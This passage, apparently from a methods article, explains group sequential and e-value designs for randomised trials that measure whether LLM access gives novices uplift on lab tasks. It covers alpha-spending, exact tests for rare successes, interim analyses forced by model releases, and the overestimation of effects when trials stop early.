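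O'Brien-Fleming is the safer choice until investigators get better at predicting the size of uplift. Pocock's boundary has an advantage when models are quickly replaced, because if the effect is as large as planned, a team has a 39% chance of an answer from the first third of its participants, which could well come before the model's successor does. But if the effect is smaller than planned, a Pocock trial will usually run to the end, and it will need more people than any of the alternatives. The planned effect can be far too large. Active Site's planners expected a difference of 21.6 percentage points and observed −1.4.

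### Alpha-spending functions

The boundaries in the table assume three equally spaced looks, but real trials rarely keep to such a schedule. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, in which 3,837 patients received either propranolol or a placebo, drew attention to this problem. Its monitoring board, the independent committee that reviews interim data, planned seven meetings and adopted O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. At the sixth meeting the test statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim analysis*, recount the criticism that followed. The board had met by the calendar, but the boundary assumed equal numbers of deaths between looks. Also, no one knew how to adjust the boundary for an additional meeting, had the board wanted one.

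Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, solved both problems by changing what the investigators fix in advance. Instead of the boundaries, the team fixes an alpha-spending function α*(t), which gives the total alpha it may have used by information fraction t. The function starts at 0 when t is 0 and rises to the full alpha when t is 1. At the first look, at t₁, the team finds the boundary c₁ that satisfies

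P[Z(t₁) ≥ c₁] = α*(t₁)

At the second look, it finds the c₂ that uses up exactly the additional allowance:

P[Z(t₁) < c₁ and Z(t₂) ≥ c₂] = α*(t₂) − α*(t₁)

Both probabilities are calculated assuming no uplift. Each boundary depends only on the current look and earlier ones, so the team doesn't have to fix the number or dates of future looks in advance, as long as the interim results don't influence the timing.

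Lan and DeMets proposed two functions that are still standard. One closely imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary:

α*(t) = 2[1 − Φ(z_{α/2} / √t)]

The other resembles Pocock's:

α*(t) = α ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z_{α/2} is the value it exceeds with probability α/2. For a one-sided α of 0.025, z_{α/2} is 2.241.

The O'Brien-Fleming formula comes from imagining a team that watches the running total B continuously and stops when it touches a horizontal line at height z_{α/2}. With no uplift, B is equally likely to go up or down after touching the line. Therefore, half of the paths that touch the line by time t are above it at t, and the probability of having touched it is twice the probability of being above it. The formula follows from calculating that probability using B(t)'s standard deviation, √t. At t = 1, the formula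 gives 2 × α/2 = α, as required.

Pocock's boundary has no such derivation, because Z would eventually cross any constant threshold if it were monitored continuously from the start. Lan and DeMets instead chose a logarithmic formula that is easy to compute and gives boundaries similar to Pocock's.

The two functions differ most early in the trial. At t = 0.5, a team with a one-sided alpha of 0.025 may have spent about 0.0015 (6% of the total) under the O'Brien-Fleming type and about 0.0155 (62%) under the Pocock type. Lan and DeMets also suggest an intermediate option, α*(t) = αt, which spends alpha evenly.

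They found the O'Brien-Fleming type boundary very strict at the earliest looks and proposed capping it at 3.5. With five looks and a one-sided 5% significance level, the cap lowers the first boundary from 4.23 to 3.50 and raises the second from 2.89 to 2.91. The other three stay the same to two decimal places. This is a small concession for a team that would feel obliged to stop if an early result were overwhelming.

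### A design with 75 people per arm

A hypothetical uplift trial has the size and assumptions of Active Site's plan: 75 people per arm, a yes-or-no outcome, and expected success rates of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the LLM arm. The model is a pinned snapshot. Participants arrive in three cohorts of 50, and the team randomises each cohort separately, 25 to each arm, so that the arms are equal in size at every look. The protocol should describe this procedure. Bodden, Hilgers and König (2025), in *Randomization in clinical trials with small sample sizes using group sequential designs*, found that only a limited number of published group sequential trials describe their randomisation in sufficient detail.

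The team must first choose alpha. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided 5%. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why a stricter level may be wise. Its investigators also proposed a one-sided 5%, because they were sure that their drugs could only help. The monitoring board asked for 2.5% and later added an equally strict boundary for harm. The trial crossed the harm boundary when 35 of the 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests had occurred among patients taking the drugs. LLM access is unlikely to cause deaths in a laboratory study, but it could make novices less successful, for instance by giving them confident bad advice. The worked design therefore uses a one-sided 2.5% for uplift.

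Next, the team chooses the O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function and calculates the cumulative allowance at each look:

- At t = 25/75 = 1/3, α* = 2[1 − Φ(2.241/√(1/3))] = 2[1 − Φ(3.88)] ≈ 0.0001.
- At t = 50/75 = 2/3, α* = 2[1 − Φ(2.241/√(2/3))] = 2[1 − Φ(2.75)] ≈ 0.006.
- At t = 1, α* = 2[1 − Φ(2.241)] = 0.025.

The first boundary is 3.710, the z-value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.0001. The second and third require numerical integration, because the team has to exclude trials that would already have stopped. Standard software gives 2.511 and 1.993. All three boundaries are close to O'Brien and Fleming's original 3.471, 2.454 and 2.004, but the first two are slightly stricter.

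To see what the boundaries demand, suppose that exactly 20% of the control arm succeeds at each stage. The z-statistic formula then gives the smallest number of successes in the LLM arm that would end the trial:

| Look | People per arm | Successes, control arm | Needed in LLM arm, O'Brien-Fleming type | Needed in LLM arm, Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 19 | 13 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 22 | 21 |
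| 3 | 75 | 15 | 26 | 28 |

Under the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary, three-quarters of the first LLM cohort would have to succeed, nearly four times the rate in the control arm. At the final look, 26 successes are enough, the same number a trial with no interim looks would have required. With Pocock's constant boundary of 2.289, the team needs only 13 successes at the first look but 28 at the last.

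Power depends on θ, the average final z-statistic, which is about 2.9 under Active Site's planning assumptions. Power must lie between about 82%, the chance that the final z exceeds 1.993, and about 83%, the chance that it would exceed 1.96 in a trial without interim looks. The looks lower power by less than one percentage point. The stricter alpha lowers it much more, since the same trial at a one-sided 5% would have about 90% power. To get back to 90%, the team would need about 95 people per arm.

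If the planned effect is real, the trial has a 2% chance of stopping at the first look and about a 44% chance of stopping by the second, and it would use about 63 people per arm on average. If the cohorts turn out uneven, the team recalculates the boundaries with the same spending function. For looks at 29% and 55% of the information (roughly 22 and 41 people per arm here) and at the end, the Washington lecture gives boundaries of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97.

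Interim looks may not save time. Three eight-week cohorts like Active Site's, run one after another, would take 24 weeks, so a trial that stopped at the second look would still last twice as long as the single-batch original. According to Stata's guide, group sequential designs are most useful when outcomes arrive quickly compared with recruitment. They therefore suit an uplift study whose participants each finish within a day or two, like Amazon's study of attack planning, much better than one with weeks of bench work. For longer tasks, interim looks save time mainly when a laboratory is too small to take everyone at once.

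A real example at almost this scale is a 1980s leukaemia trial that compared two drugs, idarubicin and daunorubicin, on whether patients went into complete remission. The investigators added O'Brien-Fleming looks after the trial had begun, with a maximum of 90 patients per arm. *Unconditional Exact Tests for Binomial Proportions in the Group Sequential Setting* (Hakhu, 2014) reports the results. After 45 patients per arm, 35 had gone into remission on idarubicin and 25 on daunorubicin. The z-statistic was 2.236, which would have been significant in a single analysis but was below the boundary of 2.863. After 65 per arm, the counts were 51 and 38, z was 2.454, and the boundary had fallen to 2.382, so the monitoring board recommended stopping. The difference between the arms had narrowed slightly, from 22 percentage points to 20, but the larger sample made it stronger evidence.

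### When only a handful of participants succeed

More than half of the patients in each arm of the leukaemia trial went into remission, but only nine participants in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks, too few for the planned z-test. Interim analyses make this problem worse because the earliest one has the fewest successes.

If 6.6% of people succeed, as in Active Site's control arm, a first look at 25 people per arm will include about three successes in total. Suppose there are five, all in the LLM arm. The z-statistic is 2.36, which crosses Pocock's boundary, and the normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.009. If those five people would have succeeded in either arm, there are 2,118,760 ways to choose them from the 50, and in 53,130 of those all five are in the LLM arm. The exact p-value is therefore 2.5%, nearly three times the approximate one and as large as the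 alpha for the entire trial.

Although the approximation makes the z-test too lenient for this particular result, it makes the test too strict on average. With a true success rate of 6.6% in both arms, the z-statistic would reach 2.289 at this look in only about 0.4% of trials, while Pocock's boundary allows 1.1%. Most trials would have too few successes to cross the boundary, so much of the alpha set aside for the first look would go unused.

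Hakhu identifies three causes. The variance of a success rate depends on the true rate, which is unknown. Counts move in whole numbers, so the test statistic jumps past the boundary instead of landing on it. With few successes, the distribution of the difference isn't bell-shaped. The combined effect depends on the sample size, the ratio between the arms and the shape of the boundary. Grayling, Mander and Wason (2017), in *A two-stage Fisher exact test for multi-arm studies with binary outcome variables*, warn that in small trials the normal approximation can substantially inflate the false-positive rate.

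One remedy is to extend Fisher's exact test to several looks, with a separate boundary for each possible total number of successes. With 25 people per arm and an allowance of 1.1% at the first look, the trial cannot stop there on a total of five successes, because even a 5–0 split has a probability of 2.5%. With six successes, a 6–0 split narrowly misses the boundary, at 1.11% against 1.10%. With seven, a 7–0 split crosses it, at 0.48%, but a 6–1 split does not.

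To find the probability of crossing the boundary at the second look, the team takes each division of successes between the arms that would have let the trial continue, multiplies its probability by the chance that the next cohort supplies the successes needed to cross, and adds up the results. Grayling, Wason and Mander (2019), in *Exact group sequential designs for two-arm experiments with Poisson distributed outcome variables*, set out the same recursion for counts of events. They make each whole-number boundary as lenient as possible without exceeding the alpha allotted to that look.

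The alternative is an exact binomial boundary, which requires the same difference in successes whatever the total. The team checks that the error stays within alpha at every possible success rate. The boundary has to be strict enough for the worst rate, so it is stricter than necessary at many others. In a worked example from a phase II trial, Grayling, Mander and Wason found their two-stage Fisher test less conservative on average than the binomial boundary. Hakhu recommends a compromise in which the team calculates Fisher's p-value at each look but relaxes the threshold as far as it can without exceeding the permitted error at any success rate. This recovers some of the power that Fisher's test loses, but takes more computation.

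Vaccine trials use a simpler calculation because they have thousands of participants and very few cases. Under the null hypothesis, each new case then falls in the vaccine arm with a fixed probability, so the number of cases there follows a binomial distribution. gsDesign's *Vaccine efficacy trial design*, part of the documentation for an R package, works through a trial with looks after 31, 48 and 68 cases. Three people receive the vaccine for each control participant, and the null hypothesis is that the vaccine prevents 30% of cases, so 67.7% of all cases would be expected in the vaccine arm. The team can stop for efficacy at the first look if 13 or fewer of the 31 cases are in the vaccine arm. This boundary uses 0.0027 of alpha, within the allowance of 0.0038, whereas a boundary of 14 cases would use 0.0077, about twice the allowance. By the final look the trial has used 0.0190 of its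 0.025, and the rest is unspent because the boundaries must be whole numbers.

An uplift trial with 75 people per arm is too small for the vaccine shortcut, but its team can easily convert each boundary into a p-value threshold and compare the p-value from Fisher's test with it. In the worked design, the three thresholds would be 0.0001, 0.006 and 0.023. To cross a boundary, the team would typically need one or two more successes in the LLM arm than with the z-statistic. The Washington lecture also suggests a permutation test. A computer reshuffles the arm labels many times and sets each boundary so that the share of reshuffled trials that have crossed by that look matches the spending function.

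None of these methods makes an early look informative when success is rare. An O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function would allow an alpha of 0.0001 at the first look. Fisher's test would then require twelve successes, all in the LLM arm, when the team could expect about three across both arms. Investigators who anticipate so few successes should drop that look or choose a primary outcome that more people reach. In the Active Site trial, for example, more than half of the participants in both arms succeeded at cell culture, so 25 people per arm would have produced about 30 successes.

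## Interim analyses forced by a model release

When a successor comes out partway through a trial, as GPT-5 did during Active Site's, a team testing a pinned model might want to analyse its data immediately because its result will soon be less useful. The team couldn't have specified the date of this analysis in the protocol, because it didn't know when the successor would be released. Whether the unplanned analysis is safe depends mainly on whether anyone who influenced its timing had seen the results, and on whether the trial continues afterwards.

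### Adding a look

An alpha-spending function does not require the dates of interim analyses to be fixed in advance. A team that planned analyses after one-third and two-thirds of its participants can therefore add another at an information fraction of 0.6 when a successor model appears, and then recalculate the later boundaries.

The investigators in REPLENISH, a trial of protein feeding in critically ill patients, planned two interim analyses among 2,502 patients but carried out a third. The *Statistical analysis plan for the replacing protein via enteral nutrition* uses O'Brien-Fleming spending for all three and sets the p-value threshold for the final analysis at 0.0412.

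The team must not decide when to look based on the results so far. DeMets and Lan consider a committee that starts meeting more often because it sees the results approaching the boundary. They calculated that more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend barely changed the false-positive rate under the two standard spending functions. They also cite a 1992 study of the worst case, which found that someone deliberately exploiting a spending function could double the error rate. With the most common functions, however, even deliberate attempts did no more harm than could reasonably happen by accident. An extra look on release day is therefore a small risk as long as the team keeps to its spending function.

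The team should still specify in advance which model release will trigger an interim analysis. Four frontier models came out during Active Site's eight-week study, so a team that chose the trigger afterwards would have had four possible dates for the analysis.

### Whether the release is independent of the trial

A developer may bring a release forward because the new model does well on benchmarks. This doesn't affect the trial's false-positive rate, because benchmark scores are unrelated to which participants were randomly assigned to which arm. The release date only has to be independent of the chance variation in the trial's data.

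Funding alone doesn't break this independence, because a developer that sees no outcomes can't react to them. But the developer can still end the study by withdrawing the money or the snapshot, so the team should be able to show that no results reached it. A developer that hosts the model may also be able to read the LLM arm's conversations. It would learn little about the control arm from them, but it could learn whether the treated participants were struggling.

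If the developer sees outcomes by arm, the team can no longer assume that the release date is independent of the trial's results. Suppose there is no uplift, and the developer sees the data at an information fraction of t = 0.6. If z is above 1.96, the developer releases the successor and the trial ends with a significant result. Otherwise the developer waits, and the trial runs to completion with the same threshold. The one-sided false-positive rate is then about 4.0% instead of 2.5%.

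A developer is more likely to prefer a finding of no uplift, and it could make one more likely by releasing the successor model while the arms still had similar results, leaving the trial too small to detect uplift. A study of potential misuse could then give false reassurance even though its false-positive rate (alpha) was exactly as planned, because alpha does not limit false negatives.

When a developer runs its own pre-release study, as Amazon did, the release is supposed to depend on the results, so the team can't treat it as an outside event.

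### Information time and calendar time

*Group sequential procedures* (Lan and DeMets, 1989) distinguishes information time, measured by the information fraction, from calendar time, the share of the scheduled duration that has passed. If the developer has announced a model's retirement date, the team knows exactly how much calendar time is left but may have little idea how many participants will finish by then.

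In such a trial, the team can spend alpha based on calendar time. DeMets and Lan describe a method in which the fraction of time elapsed determines how much alpha is available, while the amount of data determines the correlation between looks.

For example, suppose a model will be retired in 20 weeks and the team hopes to test 60 people per arm. At week 10, half the time has passed, so the O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows an alpha of 0.0015 and the boundary is 2.96. Only 20 people per arm have finished, so by information time t would be 1/3, the alpha 0.0001 and the boundary 3.71. If 60 people per arm have finished by week 20, the correlation between the test statistics at the two looks is √(20/60), or 0.58, and the final calendar-time boundary is about 1.97.

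Calendar time helps when recruitment falls short. If only 45 people per arm finish by week 20, the calendar fraction is still 1 and the full 0.025 is available. A team that kept strictly to information time would be at t = 0.75, with an allowance of only 0.0097. But if recruitment starts slowly, calendar time also leads the team to spend alpha on very little data.

*A unified framework for weighted parametric group sequential design (WPGSD)* (2021) describes a simpler rule. The team spends 0.001 of alpha at each of several dates fixed in advance and the rest at the final analysis. With three interim looks, it would have 0.022 left for the retirement date. This rule is probably the easiest to explain to non-statisticians, and it doesn't require a recruitment forecast.

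### A trial cut off at t = 0.6

A successor's release usually comes with less warning than a retirement. In the hypothetical trial with 75 people per arm, suppose 45 per arm have finished when the successor appears, so t = 0.6. *BBSadaptiveCourse13Sep2022 solutions* (2022), a set of worked answers from a course on adaptive designs, gives the boundaries for a one-sided alpha of 0.025. The O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows 0.0038 of that alpha to be used by this point, and the boundary is 2.669. If the trial continues to its planned end, the boundary there is 1.981.

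But if the trial really ends at 0.6, the team can spend all its remaining alpha, because there will be no later analysis. One earlier look at 25 people per arm would have used about 0.0001, leaving 0.0249 and a boundary of about 1.96. With nine successes among 45 controls, the LLM arm would then need 18 successes instead of 21. If the planned effect is real, the chance of detecting it rises from about 34% to 61%, still below the roughly 82% that the complete trial would have had.

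Trials of COVID-19 treatments had a similar problem, because an outbreak can end before recruitment does. *Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (Stallard, Hampson and colleagues, 2020) mentions early trials in China that stopped short of their planned size because patient numbers were falling. It advises spending all the remaining alpha at the final analysis when a trial is cut short because it is no longer feasible, provided that earlier estimates of the effect did not influence when that analysis took place.

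DeMets and Lan appear stricter. They write that investigators obviously can't claim significance when a trial stops because of external information before it reaches a boundary. The disagreement largely disappears if the protocol says in advance that a release ends the trial. Without that rule, a committee that has just seen a z of 2.1 could decide that a release is a good reason to stop, and so pick the threshold that suits its result.

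The team must also not recalculate the boundaries for its earlier looks. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024) explains that when a trial ends with more or less information than planned, statisticians keep the alpha already spent and recalculate only the final threshold. If the team redefined 45 people per arm as 100% of the information, the first look would move from t = 0.33 to t = 0.56, and its boundary would drop from 3.71 to about 2.79. A z of 3.0 at that look would become significant in retrospect, although the team had rightly continued the trial under the original boundary.

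Software can cause the opposite error, leaving alpha unspent. *Spending functions*, a chapter of the manual for the R package gsDesign, works through a trial that planned for 881 patients and ended with 875. Because the program still measures information against the original plan, the trial spends only 0.0243 of its 0.025 alpha. That loss is trivial, but in a trial that ended at t = 0.6, the same setting would leave most of the alpha unused. To prevent this, the statistician has to tell the program that the analysis is the last.

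A protocol could include a clause like this:

> If the developer makes a successor to the pinned snapshot generally available, enrolment closes at midnight UTC on that day. Anyone who has already started a task completes it with the pinned snapshot. The final analysis then uses all alpha not spent at earlier looks and excludes anyone enrolled later. Until enrolment closes, nobody who can influence the release or the end of the trial sees outcomes by arm.

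The clause should name the product line and define "successor", so that a minor update doesn't end the trial. It also has to be binding, because a team that spends the whole alpha, gets a nonsignificant result and then resumes recruitment to test again raises its false positive rate above the planned level.

Letting participants finish matters because the arms may work at different speeds. Hong and colleagues found that the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. If Active Site had stopped everyone on the day GPT-5 was released, the comparison would have partly measured speed. For tasks that take weeks, a fair alternative is to drop the whole unfinished cohort from both arms. Active Site had only one cohort, so that rule would have left it with no data.

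### Tests that stay valid whenever the trial stops

The rule for truncated trials fails if the release depended on the trial's results, and a team may not be able to prove that it didn't. Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem because their false-positive guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping.

These tests use e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* explains it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis as each pair of participants finishes. If the model makes no difference, the gambler doesn't gain money on average. If the model helps, the gambler's wealth tends to grow. Researchers can declare uplift once the wealth reaches 1/alpha, which is $40 for a one-sided alpha of 0.025.

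The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and many gamblers play this game, quitting if they reach $40. Their average wealth can't exceed the $1 they started with. If a share q of them reached $40, they would contribute at least 40q dollars to that average, so q can't be more than 1/40, or 2.5%. This limit covers the chance of *ever* reaching $40, so it applies whether the team looks once or after every pair, and no matter who decides when to stop.

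*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) describes a real case where this would have helped, the Swedish trial SWEPIS. It compared inducing labour at 41 weeks of pregnancy with waiting until 42, and stopped early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the 42-week group and none among 1,381 in the 41-week group. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but it assumes that the investigators had fixed the numbers of women in advance. The paper shows that its e-value would have justified stopping after the same number of stillbirths.

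### A worked e-value

Their test for two success rates requires only multiplication. The team first states the rates it expects, here Active Site's planning figures of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the LLM arm. The average of the two is 29.6%. Each participant then contributes a factor, which is the probability of their outcome at the expected rate for their arm, divided by its probability at the average rate:

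- Success in the LLM arm: 0.404/0.296 = 1.365
- Failure in the LLM arm: 0.596/0.704 = 0.847
- Success in the control arm: 0.188/0.296 = 0.635
- Failure in the control arm: 0.812/0.704 = 1.153

If the first LLM participant succeeds and the first control participant fails, the e-value is 1.365 × 1.153 = 1.57. If the LLM participant fails and the control participant succeeds, it is 0.54. The team updates the e-value only after complete pairs. Turner and colleagues prove that the product for each pair averages at most 1 whenever the arms have the same true success rate, whatever that rate is. A poor guess about the expected rates therefore reduces power but doesn't raise the false-positive rate. The result is also exact in small samples, so the team doesn't need the normal approximation that fails when successes are rare.

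Suppose that the successor appears after 45 pairs, with 18 successes in the LLM arm and nine in the control arm:

E = 1.365¹⁸ × 0.847²⁷ × 0.635⁹ × 1.153³⁶ ≈ 8.6

This is well short of 40, although the same data, with a z-statistic of 2.07, would have been significant in a truncated trial. The table gives the number of successes the LLM arm needs at different sample sizes if 20% of the control arm succeeds. The z-statistics ignore the small-sample correction.

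| People per arm | Successes, control arm | Needed at an O'Brien-Fleming-type look | Needed if the trial ends here | Needed for an e-value of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| 45 | 9 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| 75 | 15 | 26 | 26 | 31 |

The e-value threshold is easier to cross than the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary at 25 people per arm, about as hard at 45 and clearly harder at 75. With the e-value, however, the team can keep its current value of 8.6 and continue the trial. If the old snapshot remains available, the team can recruit more pairs next week or next year, even if it does so because the result looked promising.

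Researchers can also combine the trial's e-value with one from a trial of another model. If a separate trial of the successor gave an e-value of 5, the product of the two e-values would be 43, enough to reject the hypothesis that neither model provides uplift, but not to show which one does. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* warns against pooling automatically, because separate studies rarely test exactly the same claim.

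A developer that ends an e-value trial after seeing the data can't raise the false-positive rate above 2.5%. But it can stop the trial before much evidence has built up, so a low e-value from a short trial is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single analysis at a time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each analysis, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true effect. To construct one, the team runs an e-value test against every possible effect size and keeps the sizes it has not yet rejected.

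A confidence sequence stays valid whenever a trial is stopped, so it is wider than an ordinary interval calculated once. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* reanalyses a 1965 trial of ulcer surgery in which seven of 100 patients died after one operation and one of 100 after another. With a simulated order of arrival, the confidence sequence for the 6-point difference ended at −3.4 to 15.4 points, whereas an ordinary interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 11.4. For an uplift study, a valid range on the day of a release may be more useful than knowing whether the result is significant, because a developer choosing safeguards needs to know how large the uplift could be.

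### The cost in power

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* also provides the most direct comparison, using a simulated trial with up to 200 people per arm and success rates of 30% and 45%. With 20 looks, the e-value test detects the effect 72% of the time, while an O'Brien-Fleming-type design detects it 86% of the time. With five looks, the figures are 69% and 87%. The e-value test is more cautious than necessary, with an actual false-positive rate of about 1.2% for 20 looks.

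The gap in power depends on the size of the effect. With five looks, a control rate of 10% and a 20-point effect, the two methods have almost equal power, at 98% and 99.9%. With a control rate of 30% and a 10-point effect, the e-value test has only 26% power, compared with 55% for the other method. For the hypothetical uplift trial, a rough calculation gives the e-value test just under 70% power if the team checks after every pair, compared with about 82% for the group sequential design.

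A badly chosen bet makes this worse. In the main simulation, the gambler does best by staking 31% of current wealth on each pair. Staking 10% cuts power from 72% to 12%, because the wealth grows too slowly, and staking 50% cuts it to 59%. This risk matters for uplift studies because Active Site's planners and the outside forecasters all expected a much larger effect than the trial found. Turner and colleagues offer a version that estimates the success rates as the data come in. In their simulations, it needed about as many participants on average as Fisher's exact test in a fixed-size trial, but the team has to be prepared for a larger maximum.

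Other comparisons broadly agree. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) found that its e-value method often rejected the null hypothesis sooner than O'Brien and Fleming's method and about as soon as Pocock's. It also notes that methods with a fixed maximum sample size tend to have more power than open-ended ones.

Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, prove that e-value tests and adaptive designs are formally equivalent, in that statisticians can rewrite either as the other. But people use them differently. Designers of adaptive trials try to use the whole alpha by the end, whereas people who use e-value tests usually hold some back so that the trial can continue, and a single test can't do both fully.

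Turner and colleagues favour e-values for their flexibility. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* recommends group sequential methods when the looks follow an agreed schedule and power is the priority, and e-values when unplanned looks or a later continuation are likely. A look triggered by a model release is unplanned, but a spending function can easily handle one or two extra looks. An independent team should probably use a spending function, with a clause for truncation, if the developer sees no outcomes. The e-value is worth the loss of power when the developer can see the data or the team expects to resume the trial after a pause.

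A team can also calculate both, as long as it names one as primary, because declaring uplift when either test succeeds would raise the false-positive rate. In the 20-look simulation with a real effect, only the group sequential test succeeded in 14.1% of trials, and only the e-value test succeeded in 0.2%. As a secondary analysis, the e-value would therefore rarely detect an effect that the group sequential test missed, but it would still be valid if the team later learned that the release had depended on the trial's results.

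## Stopping early because uplift is clear

Suppose a team plans to test 76 people per arm in an uplift trial of a pinned model, with a one-sided alpha of 2.5% and one interim look at the halfway point. At that look, 12 of 38 people in the LLM arm have succeeded (31.6%) and 3 of 38 in the control arm (7.9%). The difference is 23.7 percentage points and z is about 2.59. With two equally spaced looks, the team would stop and declare uplift if it had chosen Pocock's boundary, which is 2.178, but would continue if it had chosen O'Brien and Fleming's, which is 2.796 at halfway.

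Because there are only 15 successes, both teams should check the result with Fisher's exact test. It gives a p-value of 0.0095, which is below Pocock's cutoff of 0.0147 but above O'Brien and Fleming's cutoff of 0.0026, so the teams would still disagree.

Both boundaries limit false positives to 2.5% over the whole trial, so they differ mostly in when they allow the trial to stop. If three more people in each arm succeeded during the second half, the model would have made no difference in that half, but the final z would still be 2.12, above O'Brien and Fleming's final boundary of 1.977.

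MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis, came close to stopping early. Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II* as a two-look trial with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. At the interim analysis, 27 of 101 patients on the extract and 12 of 97 on placebo had found relief, giving a z-statistic of 2.54. The trial continued, and the final z-statistic was 2.72, well above the final boundary.

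For a misuse assessment, the Pocock boundary is more useful if the immediate decision is whether to tighten safeguards, because a developer can relax them again if the uplift turns out to be small. That is a reason to depart from the usual preference for O'Brien-Fleming, provided the team chooses Pocock in the protocol and not after seeing a z of 2.59. O'Brien-Fleming is still better if the purpose is to publish a figure for how much the model helps novices.

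### Testing for more than zero uplift

Neither boundary shows whether the uplift is large enough to worry about. *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* describes the standard test, in which the null hypothesis is an effect of exactly zero. Crossing the upper boundary is therefore evidence that the model helps by some amount, which could be a single percentage point.

To show more than that, the team has to test against a margin M, the largest uplift it would consider tolerable. The null hypothesis becomes that uplift is at most M, and the test statistic is

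z = (p₁ − p₀ − M) / √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

The standard error uses each arm's own success rate, because the rates are no longer equal under the null hypothesis. In the example it is 8.7 points. With a margin of 5 points, z is 2.14, just short of Pocock's boundary, and with a margin of 10 points, z is 1.57. The team that stopped would have shown that there was uplift, but not that it was above 5 points.

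The FDA used a margin when licensing COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of cases in the trial, and the lower end of its confidence interval, adjusted for interim looks, had to be above 30%. The FDA's slides list the same thresholds for emergency authorisation after a planned interim analysis (FDA, 2020). One reason for the licensing thresholds was that the risk of deploying a weakly effective vaccine rises with the number of vaccines in late-stage trials. The same reasoning applies to AI, because if researchers test every new model against zero uplift, they will eventually report uplift for several that hardly help anyone.

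Showing that an effect exceeds a margin takes more participants than showing that it exceeds zero. If the effect is 21.6 points, as Active Site planned for, and the margin is 10, the trial has to detect the remaining 11.6 points, which takes about (21.6/11.6)² ≈ 3.5 times as many people. Someone also has to choose the margin before the trial starts. It can't be derived from statistics alone, because it depends on how many people might try the task and how much harm one success could do.

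### Why early estimates are too large

An observed difference is the true effect plus chance variation. A trial stops early only if the observed difference is large, so the trials that stop are disproportionately those in which chance favoured the LLM arm. In the example, with three successes in the control arm, stopping under Pocock's boundary requires at least 11 in the LLM arm, a difference of 21 points. If the true uplift were 10 points, any team that stopped on such a result would report an estimate more than twice the true uplift.

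If SE is the standard error at the look, c the boundary and δ the true uplift, the average estimate among trials that stop there is

δ + SE × φ(c − δ/SE) / [1 − Φ(c − δ/SE)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area below a given point. With a standard error of 9 points, the formula gives:

| True uplift | Chance of stopping, Pocock | Average estimate if stopped, Pocock | Chance of stopping, O'Brien-Fleming | Average estimate if stopped, O'Brien-Fleming |
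|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 14% | 24 points | 5% | 29 points |
| 20 points | 52% | 27 points | 28% | 31 points |
| 30 points | 88% | 32 points | 70% | 34 points |

Trials that stop early because uplift is clear tend to overestimate it. The overestimate is largest when the true uplift is small, but such trials seldom stop early. A stricter stopping boundary makes the overestimate larger because only more extreme results can cross it.

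Trials that continue tend to underestimate uplift, because the trials with the luckiest results have already stopped. Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2023) show in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* that this underestimate is generally smaller than the overestimate in trials that stop early. Averaged over all trials, both stopped and completed, the bias is small and upward, and it is most noticeable in small trials.

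### The dispute over stopped trials

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 medical trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 matched trials that had not, covering 63 questions, to estimate the overestimate in real trials. Reviewers who couldn't see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare. For each question, Bassler and colleagues divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others, so a ratio below 1 means the stopped trials reported more benefit.

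The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the completed trials showed a treatment cutting deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was larger in trials with fewer events, meaning patients who had the outcome being studied. The ratio was 0.37 for trials that stopped with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more. A formal stopping rule made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the number of events.

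Several statisticians objected. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that the study had grouped trials by their results, so the groups' results were bound to differ. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, averaged over all its possible results, and that early stopping causes negligible bias by this standard. They thought leaving stopped trials out of a pooled estimate would do more harm. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that a trial stopped early tends to overestimate the benefit, but considered the error modest, correctable and a poor reason to keep a trial going.

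Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when the pooled results included the stopped trials. They also suggested that an apparent success can discourage later trials, which leaves the inflated result uncorrected.

The critics are right that 0.71 overstates the fault in the method. But someone reading a single uplift study that stopped early has only one result, which was selected for being large, and no others to average it with. Nobody is likely to repeat the trial once the model has been replaced.

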